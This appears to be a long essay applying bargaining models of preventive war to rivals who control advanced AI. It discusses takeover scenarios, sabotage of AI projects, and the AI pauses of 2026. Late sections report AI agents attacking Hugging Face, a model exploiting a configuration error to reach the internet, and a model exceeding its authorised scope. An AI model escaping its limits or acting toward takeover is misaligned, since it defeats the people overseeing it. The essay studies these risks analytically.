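Bob would like to be bound by the deal because he gains from it too. A war now is worth only 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 to him, and any permanent split that gives Alice between 60% and 80% leaves both of them better off than fighting. But next year, keeping his word will be worth 3 to Bob, while demanding 80% for himself will be worth 8, and Alice will have to accept it. She can foresee this, so she has little reason to rely on his promise today, even though it is sincere. Bob therefore loses the gains from the deal because he will be free to break it.

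Neither side has to be greedy or deceived for one to attack. Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. Before 1914, Austria and Germany worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans, where Austria's interests were at stake. Russian leaders might have wanted to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon is cautious about how much this fear explains, even in this case. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so the fear of decline probably made them more willing to risk a war without being enough to cause one.

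Bob, the rising side, may also be able to prevent an attack by giving up some of the sources of his new strength or sharing them with Alice. Her later chance of winning may then stay high enough that she no longer wants to attack. Fearon sees something like this in the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too.

### What makes waiting harder or easier

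The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. Suppose Alice's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.3 in ten equal yearly steps of 0.04. Bob can then keep the peace without making a binding promise. In the first year he has to give her 96% of that year's benefit, which together with her prospects for the following year is just enough to make waiting worth 6 to her. Her share then falls by four percentage points a year, to 60% in the tenth. Bob gives up most of the benefit for ten years but avoids the war that would follow if Alice lost the same amount of power in one year. Powell's general result is that war follows when the shift in power within a single period is larger than the total amount the two sides save by not fighting.

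Alice's choice also depends on whether she can see the shift coming. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* argues that it will be hard to detect when AI gives one side a decisive capability, so rivals have reason to act before then. The model supports this. Suppose peace gives Alice 70% of the benefit every year, but in any year Bob might pull ahead and cut her chance of winning to 0.3. She does better to strike now if the yearly chance of this happening exceeds about 3%.

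In this model, a more patient controller has more reason to strike first. If Alice valued each year only half as much as the one before, the whole stream would be worth just 2 to her. Striking would be worth 0.7 × 2 − 1 = 0.4, so she would rather take her 1 this year than fight for later years. At a discount factor of 0.9, she attacks. This is uncomfortable for supporters of a long reflection, because the concern for the distant future that makes them want to wait also gives them more reason to fight for it.

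The calculation treats the loss from war as a fixed amount, which matters less the more Alice values the future. Powell also considers wars that destroy a fraction of everything from then on. With the same fall from 0.7 to 0.3, and with the declining side free to set the later terms, a very patient Alice would strike only if war destroyed less than about 29% of the prize. Patient actors should therefore be much more reluctant to start a war that does permanent damage than one that causes a fixed loss.

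The model also assumes that whatever Bob gets is worthless to Alice. That is too pessimistic if both are still deliberating and she thinks he might end up with decent values. Suppose instead that she values Bob's share of the future at some fraction of her own. On the original figures, she prefers to wait only if that fraction is at least 83%, even though at that level she would rather let him run everything than fight him. Mild goodwill towards a rival is therefore not enough to make her wait.

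Finally, a controller might strike first because deterrence is expensive. Alice and Bob might be able to deter each other indefinitely, but only if each spends a large part of their income on defence every year. Powell shows that if both are very patient, at least one will prefer war whenever it would destroy a smaller share of resources than the two spend on arms. If war would permanently destroy 15% of their resources and mutual deterrence uses up 20% every year, at least one of them has a reason to attack, even if no shift in power is coming. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. An indefinite holding pattern between AI controllers has the same weakness, unless they can make defence cheap.

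### Herd's argument about many controllers

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's two mechanisms directly to AI. It argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war in the run-up to one state building superintelligence. (It calls such a war pre-emptive, but a state that attacks because its rival is about to become far stronger has a preventive motive.)

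Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, is worried about what happens when obedient AI has many owners. Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Herd originally argued as follows:

1. Developers will build the first AGIs to follow orders. This is probably easier than giving them good values, and people in charge of such projects like power and prefer their own values to humanity's average.
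2. Nobody carries out a *pivotal act*, which here means using AGI to prevent anyone else from building more of it. If progress is fairly gradual, early systems will be too weak to do this cleanly. An attempt might fail or lead to nuclear war, and the people in charge may lack the nerve.
3. AGI spreads to more and more controllers, and becomes able to improve itself without human help.
4. Sooner or later somebody tells their AGI to hide, improve itself and take over. Whoever does so first probably wins.
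5. The result is disaster. Cruel people may order the first attack while better people are still hoping for peace, and then humanity faces extinction or a permanent dystopia.

Herd compares the fourth step to a *prisoner's dilemma* with many players, played only once. In such a game, each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody attacked. "Played only once" is fair if losing is final, for the same reason that daily meetings don't help the gunslingers. But a prisoner's dilemma requires more than mutual fear, because even a controller who is *certain* the others are peaceful must gain by attacking them. In the bargaining model, this requires a large first-strike advantage compared with the cost of war.

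Eli Tyre's *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* asks more carefully what has to be true for someone to need to act first. Tyre starts from the claim that nobody can defeat a superintelligence that is out to defeat them, so the only safe course is to prevent anyone from switching it on. The claim depends on how a war between AI systems would be fought. According to Herd's quotation of Tyre's conclusion, the decisive method of attack has to meet two conditions:

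- It favours the attacker, or else it favours whichever side is more intelligent.
- An attacker can develop and use it cheaply or quietly.

If either condition fails, waiting becomes safer. Where defenders have the advantage and aren't outclassed in intelligence, Alice can let Bob attack and beat him. If an attack needs enormous and visible preparations, she has time to respond once they begin. Tyre still thinks the conditions are quite likely to hold, because of what economists would call adverse selection. The point seems to be that an attacker will choose, from every available method, the one that needs the fewest resources and is quietest and hardest to stop. Even if most methods favour the defender, a single exception could then be enough to defeat Alice. Tyre called the post "semi-half baked" and invited corrections, so it is best read as a useful list of what the argument requires.

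### If the first attack wins, was stopping the spread easy?

A commenter on Herd's essay pointed out that two of its steps seem to contradict each other. If the first attacker wins, then the attack is a successful pivotal act. But if a pivotal act is too hard, then even a successful attacker can't stop somebody else from building a new AGI and overthrowing the attacker, so attacking first gains little.

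Herd replied that an act can succeed and still be difficult. A pivotal act during gradual progress is likely to be bloody and dangerous, so decent people will put it off until it has become even bloodier. The person who finally does it may be the worst of the controllers.

The reply saves the argument only if attacks become more decisive as AI improves. Early on, the leader could stop the others only with terrible losses and a good chance of failure. Later, a controller could win outright, and by then many more people could try. If a later attack still couldn't stop newcomers, the commenter's objection would stand, and a sensible controller would have much less reason to start a war, because the winner would soon face another challenger.

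Herd changed the prediction within two days of publishing the essay, after discussing it with readers. Herd now thought the danger was so obvious that the first group or groups to control AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act before AGI spread, even if that was risky. This is the preventive case again, because the leader acts while the odds are still good and before others catch up, as Alice does when her chance of winning is about to fall from 0.7 to 0.3.

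*"Pivotal Act" Intentions* rejects the arguments for having one team forcibly shut down every other AGI project, and holds that the idea harms the institutions that adopt it. One possible harm, suggested by the security dilemma, is that rivals who suspect a laboratory of planning such a shutdown have a reason to attack it first, whether or not it ever meant to go through with the plan.

Herd's final view depends heavily on how many controllers there are. Herd thinks a handful of AI systems under a few governments might coexist for some time, as nine nuclear powers have so far, but not indefinitely, unless the systems devise forms of cooperation that Herd had not yet seen anyone propose. The number of controllers would matter even if none of them feared the others. With ten times as many controllers, each independently as likely as before to defect, ten years would be as risky as a century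 with the original number.

Herd therefore hopes that the first people to hold such power will see the danger and agree on a worldwide halt. They would share the benefits widely enough to win other governments over, "at least on paper", and use their AGI to enforce the halt with as little force as possible. They would then use the AGI to work out how to build an AI with good values of its own, before somebody worse took control.

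## Do the conditions for a first strike hold between AI powers?

In the bargaining model, peace breaks down when power is about to shift far and quickly, and an attack could stop the shift with acceptable losses. Whether rival AI powers will be in that position is partly an empirical question. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three scenarios in which a state might go to war over AGI. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state's.

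RAND, an American policy research organisation, published a version of the study. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the study's four main variables: the kind of power shift a leader expects, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable. If the yearly risk of a first strike is low, the total risk stays small over a short race but adds up over a long period of reflection.

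### Short leads and large gaps in power

The best AI developers are not far ahead of everyone else. The main finding of Edwards and Emberson's May 2026 analysis is its title, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. Anyone can download and run an open model, so if that lag holds, a capability that only one company has today will be available to any well-equipped rival within months. Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the gap in capabilities matters more than who crosses some threshold first. If China always stayed nearly level with the United States, reaching artificial superintelligence (ASI) a week later wouldn't ruin China.

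But how much power a four-month lead gives depends on how fast AI is improving. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors, and notes that a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. Suppose Alice reaches that speed four months before Bob. By the time he gets there, she has made progress that would have taken 40 months at the old rate. Bob is still only four months behind, but the gap between their systems is ten times as large as a four-month lead used to produce. Alice could also use those months to interfere with his project, so he might never get there.

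The number of chips matters too. If Alice and Bob run the same model but Alice has ten times as many chips, she can run roughly ten times as many AI scientists, engineers and hackers. Bob could steal every new model she develops and still fall behind. Delaney raises this problem for China, which has less computing power than the US and might be unable to compete even if it had American models.

Other factors also slow how quickly better AI turns into power. RAND (2026) compares the competition between nations to a pentathlon, in which developing AGI is one event, and military use and adoption across the economy are others. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive unevenly across fields. Even in fields where superintelligence helps, validating the discoveries and manufacturing the products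 could take years. This delay matters for peace even if the final gap in power is large, because Bob can compensate Alice for a gradual shift but not for a sudden one.

### Can the attacker stop the other side from hitting back?

Herd's argument about many controllers depends on attack being much easier than defence. Herd thinks physics favours the attacker, because blowing things up is much easier than building things that survive. One objection is that biotechnology comes closest to favouring attackers this much, and few other fields come close. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that attackers have the advantage in biology, where a pathogen copies itself while defenders are still looking for a treatment. They say the same of critical infrastructure, because power and water systems may run on unpatched software for years or even decades. They concede that frequently updated software, such as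 the Chrome browser, is more resilient.

These examples may be a poor guide to much stronger AI. Garfinkel and Dafoe asked in 2019 how the balance between attack and defence scales, and a simple example shows why it could shift as AI improves. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender are equally good at finding them. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one flaw that the defender has missed. If each side has a 0.1% chance of finding any given flaw, the attacker has about a 10% chance of getting in. At 50%, the attacker is practically certain to get in, and at 99.9%, its chance is back to about 10%. In this example, better AI helps attackers first and defenders later, provided the defenders install their repairs promptly and don't keep adding new flaws.

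Even if Alice can do terrible damage, she gains from striking first only if she can prevent or limit Bob's retaliation. A plague, for example, might kill most of his population but leave his nuclear missiles in working order. Where both sides can destroy each other and neither can prevent retaliation, weapons that favour attack can help to keep the peace.

The important question is whether AI could disarm a nuclear power. Hendrycks and colleagues mention sensors that locate submarines, AI that finds every mobile launcher, and missile defences that can stop any remaining missiles. Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence would struggle, because a state can isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and an attempt to jam its launchers by other means would probably miss some, leaving potentially dozens of warheads. But *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, by pimpale,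 estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI could break out of nuclear deterrence in two to five years, because it could answer each new countermeasure faster than the defender could adapt. AI should also help states hide their forces. Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, recommends that American forces use it for deception and cyber resilience, among other things.

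The length of the lead also matters. The models in *The polarity problem* depend on how long an attack takes to develop, how long the defence takes, and how far the defender lags behind. In the simplest case, the attack works if it is ready before the defence. Suppose Alice's attack takes two years to develop and Bob is four months behind her. Bob has 20 months to prepare, so Alice's lead helps her only if the defence takes nearly as long to develop as the attack. If Bob is three years behind, her attack is ready before he starts on a defence.

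### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals can stop each other from ever getting such a lead. They call the arrangement *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that makes a bid for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to wreck the project before it is finished. They could do so in increasingly drastic ways:

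1. Spying on the developers, to learn what to target.
2. Covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

They think the AI superpowers are already in this position, because large data centres are so hard to protect. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long as normal construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

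This kind of stalemate has some appeal for people who want time to reflect. It could begin without lengthy treaty negotiations, and a bid for decisive advantage might end with broken machines instead of a war. But its inventors say it "is not meant to persist for decades", so a reflection lasting centuries would need other protection.

Delaney divides the argument into three claims, taking the United States as the leader and China as the follower, and puts a rough probability on each, given the ones before it:

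- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
- China responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
- The United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60%).

Multiplying these figures gives about a 25% chance that MAIM accurately describes what will happen. They also imply a 17% chance that China carries out serious sabotage and the United States refuses to back down. That outcome could start a world war, but it might not, because the sabotage might consist only of cyberattacks.

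### What rivals can see

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, discusses the danger that a state may fail to notice a rival's AI progress, and so fail to deter it, or may attack over progress that hasn't happened. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, model designs and uses of data. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American policymakers said they were surprised. DeepSeek had spent much less and used less infrastructure than its American competitors, so a count of data centres would have been misleading. Progress might also come too quickly for intelligence agencies to follow, or be spread across a dozen or more laboratories. Spying is also risky, because agents who check a rival's progress can steal its work and help their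 own side catch up.

An invented example shows how much damage false alarms could do. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any year that Bob is about to pull ahead. Alice's intelligence service detects 90% of real cases but also raises a false alarm in 10% of the other years. Any given alarm then has only about a 16% chance of being real.

She might attack anyway. On the earlier figures for a rival who might suddenly pull ahead, striking is worth 6 to her and waiting after an alarm is worth about 5.8, so she does better to strike whenever an alarm sounds. That happens in nearly 12% of years, which gives her roughly a 70% chance of starting a war within ten years, most likely by mistake. If her service raised false alarms in only 1% of quiet years, about two thirds of alarms would be real, and alarms would come once every 36 years on average.

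MAIM's defenders can reply that Alice has options between war and doing nothing. She could respond to a doubtful alarm with a small cyberattack, which would do much less harm than a war if the alarm were false. Delaney argues that red lines are uncertain too, because no single event marks the moment when a rival's AI becomes intolerable. The leader might therefore expand its training runs a little at a time without ever giving anyone a clear reason to act. But uncertainty can also deter. A Russian pilot, for example, has reason to be cautious because he doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot him down. The leader can also learn roughly where the line is if sabotage begins at a low level. All this takes time, and a tenfold speed-up would leave very little.

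Mazarr expects each side to examine the other's research with something close to paranoia rather than bargain calmly, and he thinks the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He also expects progress to be slow and uneven, which makes this less likely, and he saw little sign that Chinese experts feared China would soon be decisively weaker. But he accepts that leaders' perceptions matter as much as the facts.

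*Infinite Potential*, a RAND study (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025), provides some evidence of how those perceptions affect decisions. In its series of exercises about the arrival of AGI, participants who thought AGI would give the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the US government's normal procedures. Clark concludes from the study that leaders who believe AI might become very powerful are more likely to attack. This is awkward, because telling leaders how powerful it might become seems obviously right.

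Fear also depends on what each side expects the winner to do. Delaney notes that the United States has sometimes tried to replace governments that challenged its core interests, and that little could restrain it once it had a decisive advantage. But even if victory were guaranteed, the United States might leave China alone, either because a few surviving Chinese missiles could inflict heavy losses or because it had more to gain from trade and growth. The bargaining model assumes that a stronger Bob will take everything he can get, which is a reasonable worst case but not a certainty.

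### Would a strike settle anything?

In the model, the winner of a war keeps the whole prize, but an attack that only delays a rival is worth much less. If Bob can rebuild in six months, Alice must soon attack again, and each attack gives him more reason to move his work underground or spread it over many sites. Mazarr doubts that even the first attack would succeed, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney thinks a determined China could do quite well without nuclear weapons while computing power remains so concentrated. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, though as part of a wider conflict with the United States.

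Researchers disagree about whether states should protect these sites. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to agree not to fortify them, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept both superpowers open to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make AI systems and their surroundings more resilient, so that a state can live through the transition without racing. Mazarr also favours hiding, dispersing and hardening the sites. He argues that MAIM draws the wrong lesson from the Cold War, because nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on a standing threat to attack first.

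*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of ballistic attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. The transition may be the most dangerous period, because a buried data centre takes years to build, and rivals who expect that they could not destroy it once it was finished have a reason to strike before then. Hardening AI projects therefore creates the same danger as other shifts in power, and would be safer if both sides did it gradually and at about the same time.

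Secure retaliation looks like the better basis for a long holding pattern. Each side must still keep its weapons safe from new technology, but nobody has to judge correctly, year after year, whether a rival's research has gone too far.

### More than two controllers

Third parties can make a first strike less attractive. Suppose five equal controllers share a prize worth 10, so each has 2. If Alice launches a surprise attack on Bob, she has an 80% chance of taking his share and a 20% chance of losing her own, and she loses 1 from the war either way. Attacking is worth 0.8 × 4 − 1 = 2.2, barely more than the 2 she has. If she and Bob were the only controllers, the same odds would make an attack worth 7, compared with 5 for an even split. With five controllers, even a modest chance that the other three would punish her makes peace the better choice.

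That protection disappears if one attack can defeat everyone. With an 80% chance of beating all four rivals at once, Alice is back to 7. Herd has a similar situation in mind, and thinks a world with a hundred controllers would be too unstable to last more than a few years. More controllers also means more chances for one to misread another, since five controllers form 10 pairs and twenty form 190.

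With sabotage, by contrast, whoever attacks Alice's project risks her revenge while all her other rivals share the benefit. Each therefore has some reason to hope that another will do it, but one willing saboteur is enough. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attempt sabotage, because Russia can't otherwise compete in AI.

### Would superhuman advisers prevent a war?

Controllers of very powerful AI would have extremely good advice. The AI could warn them before carrying out an order that was likely to end in disaster, and it could probably find a cooperative plan that left everyone better off, if one existed. A more ambitious version of this argument is that AI systems would estimate each other's strength so accurately that the weaker side would concede without a fight.

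Such advice would help most to prevent wars that start from ignorance. A superhuman analyst might have corrected Russia's overconfidence in 1904, and it might cut Alice's false alarms to a tolerable number. But Bob's adviser, being obedient to him, would help him bluff. According to AI Frontiers, states might use advanced AI to design propaganda that conceals their progress. Alice's adviser would then have to detect deception by a system about as capable as itself.

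Better information could also end a peace that rested on a mistake. If Alice thinks a surprise attack has a 55% chance of success and the true figure is 80%, an honest adviser gives her a reason to attack. The same adviser removes her reason to attack if she has overestimated the chance at 80% when it is really 55%.

The commitment problem would remain, because it doesn't come from ignorance. If striking is worth 6 to Alice and Bob's best credible terms are worth only 4.6, a superhuman adviser asked only what serves her interests should recommend the attack.

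So advisers would have to change the situation as well as describe it. They might find ways to slow the shift in power, or to share its sources so that neither side fell behind. Delaney mentions a more direct possibility, that the United States could require its AI never to help overthrow a foreign government and to block any attempt to build a new AI without the same safeguard. China would need some way to check that the rule was there and couldn't be removed, and Delaney doubts that the Americans would accept such a strict limit. They would also have to give up some of the AI's obedience, because a system that does whatever its controller wants would help her break the promise as soon as she changed her mind.

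## Have states and laboratories held back when they could press ahead?

In the bargaining model, a leader whose rival is about to catch up often has good reason to attack. The United States was in roughly that position from 1945 to 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union was working hard to build some, but it didn't attack. In 2026, leading AI companies also stopped or delayed valuable work, although this put them at some disadvantage. So people with a lead sometimes hold back, but some of their reasons wouldn't apply to a controller who is waiting to find out what to value.

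### The American nuclear monopoly

In September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior American science policymakers, advised the Secretary of War that other countries could catch up with the United States within four years. The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, came less than a year later than they had estimated, but it still surprised most American intelligence and military planners (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*).

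Some people did want the United States to use its nuclear monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy an unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of the bomb. Calls for preventive war continued after the monopoly ended. Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, made one in a public speech in August 1950, and the Truman administration disowned it.

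NSC-68, a strategy paper that reached President Truman in April 1950, gives the clearest official reasons for not launching an unprovoked attack on the Soviet Union. Many Americans would find such an attack morally repugnant, and it probably wouldn't work. The paper predicts that atomic bombing alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender, and that Soviet forces could still take over most of Europe and Asia.

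The practical objection would have been even stronger a few years earlier, because the United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947. James Byrnes, Truman's Secretary of State, began as a hawk but moved towards cooperation in late 1945 after finding that the bomb gave him little help in negotiations with the Soviets. In the bargaining model, Alice also does better to wait if her chance of winning a war now is 50% instead of 70%. Striking is then worth only 4 to her, while waiting can get her 4.6 under the best terms that Bob would later honour.

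This makes it hard to know how much the moral objection mattered. American leaders never had to choose between their scruples and an easy victory. A controller whose AI could disarm a rival quickly and with few deaths would face that choice, and both reasons in NSC-68 would be weaker.

The United States did not slow down either. It had more than 100 bombs by 1949 and tested a much more powerful hydrogen bomb in 1952. The two superpowers together had more than 10,000 warheads by 1959. This is a fairly good precedent for decoupling, but a poor one for any holding pattern that requires rivals to stop building.

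### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The United States did offer to give up its nuclear monopoly, on conditions. In March 1946, a State Department committee published the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, based on work by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants. The consultants thought inspections wouldn't be enough, so they wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and other fissionable materials and carry out every activity that could lead to a weapon. The Americans would hand over their bombs and factories in stages.

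The consultants also planned for the deal's collapse. The authority would spread its reactors and plants across several countries in a "strategic balance", so that no country would be far ahead if the deal broke down. This is a sensible answer to the commitment problem, because a promise is easier to rely on when breaking it brings little advantage.

Truman's negotiator, the financier Bernard Baruch, changed the plan before presenting it to the United Nations in June 1946. The original report relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch wanted swift and certain penalties that no country could veto, possibly including atomic attack. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources as a first step, so the Soviets would have revealed secrets while the Americans still had all their bombs and could have walked away after giving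 up very little.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, countered with a total ban that required all existing bombs to be destroyed within three months. Each country would set its own penalties for violations, and the veto would stay. Each side was in effect asking the other to give up its main advantage first. The final vote in December 1946 was ten in favour and none against, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

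A better order of steps might not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that its failure was "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes would have been enough. The United States and the Soviet Union had conflicting interests around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. By the middle of 1946 the American administration had given up hope and was negotiating mainly for propaganda. The Soviets were doing the same, and also hoped to learn about the American programme. Both countries kept developing bombs throughout the talks.

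The Acheson-Lilienthal Report seems to have been a sincere proposal, and many members of the public took it seriously. It would normally have looked naive, but it became official policy within a year of Hiroshima because people had just lived through a terrible war and had seen what the bomb could do. That's encouraging for anyone with a radical plan for AI. But the support was thin, and it included people who backed the plan because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse.

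### How often do states attack nuclear programmes?

We can't infer much about how states usually behave from one case. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons have been attacked more than a dozen times since 1941, most famously when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Fuhrmann calls such attacks relatively rare, but they average at least one every seven years. Some took place during wars already under way, so they are weaker evidence about whether a country would start a war to stop a rival's programme.

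Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, looked for a pattern. They collected every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a country struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Counting the plans as well as the attacks is useful here, since a plan that leaders seriously considered and then dropped is a case of restraint. The authors then tested statistically whether three conditions made such cases more likely:

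- The two countries had fought each other before.
- The country developing nuclear technology was highly autocratic.
- The two countries had divergent foreign policy interests.

The results supported all three. For earlier violent conflict, the estimated coefficient was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The link is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain, since the data are compatible with anything from about 0.9 to 4.8. Fox and colleagues reran the original code on the original data in 2020 and got the same figure, which rules out an error in the calculation but not a problem with the data.

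Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor international condemnation seemed to deter attackers. States accepted substantial risks when they thought a particular country's bomb would seriously threaten them. This is a bad sign for a holding pattern, because it suggests that fear outweighs the usual reasons for restraint.

Fuhrmann's count probably makes the outlook for the United States and China seem worse than it is, because the targets in the count had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas both of these countries do. The three conditions fit the pair to some extent, since China is highly autocratic, the two countries' interests diverge, and they fought each other in Korea. But the Korean War was more than seventy years ago, and the United States did not attack China's nuclear programme before the first Chinese test in 1964, even though the war was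 much more recent then.

### What carries over to AI?

Zaidi and Dafoe list several ways in which AI differs from early nuclear technology, and most of them make restraint harder. Private companies are developing AI and will probably keep doing so whatever governments decide. AI is already valuable across the economy, whereas the economic value of nuclear power was unclear in the 1940s. Nuclear tests and missile deployments are easier to detect than progress in software.

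Perhaps the most important difference is that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off. Once a country can be sure of hitting back after a surprise attack, more warheads add little. The United States could lose its monopoly and still be fairly safe, because the Soviet Union couldn't keep gaining power by building more bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious plateau of this kind for AI, so a leader who lets a rival catch up can't assume that the competition will settle down.

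Other differences, though, should make cooperation easier today than it was in 1946. The United States and the Soviet Union had incompatible economic systems and knew little about each other. Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that the great powers had less directly opposed interests and much better information than that. Today's leaders also have decades of experience living beside a nuclear rival, which American leaders in 1946 lacked.

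The monopoly also provides no evidence about restraint over centuries, because it lasted only four years. That is longer than an AI developer can expect its lead to last, but much shorter than most estimates of how long a reflection would take.

### Promises that depend on the competition

Anthropic, a leading AI company, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

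OpenAI had already made a similar exception for itself. In April 2025 it announced that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας* (2025), a Greek report based on a TechCrunch article. OpenAI said it would first check that the risks had really changed, publicly admit that it was making an adjustment, and satisfy itself that the adjustment didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

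A company would want such a clause because a careful developer that stops alone may only hand the lead to a careless one. But if every company will pause only when it has a significant lead, at most one will be willing to pause at any time, and none will be in a close race, when a pause would be most useful.

These clauses matter for the instability argument because they show how waiting can fail even if nobody plans to defect. Developers who would all sincerely prefer to go slower can still write policies that keep them racing.

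### The pauses of 2026

Later in the year, the companies acted more cautiously than their policies required. OpenAI stopped work several times. By July it had withdrawn internal access to a model designed to work alone for long periods, because the model had misbehaved in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught. OpenAI restored limited access after adding safeguards, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

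A larger pause followed in August. OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and the company had early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach a critical level of hacking ability. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models planned for release and put its largest planned run on hold. Tighter security brought significant costs and delays to its research, and monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August.

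In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026) after an 11-day pause (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

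OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). This is stronger evidence of restraint than a short training pause, because the company gave up a product it could have been selling.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), appealed to the whole AI industry: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He wanted outside evaluators to have the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and limits, and eventually some coordination with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed the call but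 expected research to continue, with companies perhaps keeping new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports.

Musk's version would do little for a holding pattern, because a company that keeps its most powerful system to itself still gains power, and its rivals can see less of what it has.

### How much did Anthropic give up?

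On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off *pretraining* its next model, the long and expensive first stage of building one. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company had decided to require better security and alignment before training the next generation, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation in full.

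Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest American rival, a complete halt of six weeks would use up almost half its lead. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so the same halt would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it.

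Anthropic actually gave up less, because it continued its smaller-scale research. But it also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

A second measure shows the competitive pressure more clearly. Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the gap to investors and the fear of falling behind. Anthropic had gone public on the Nasdaq less than two weeks earlier.

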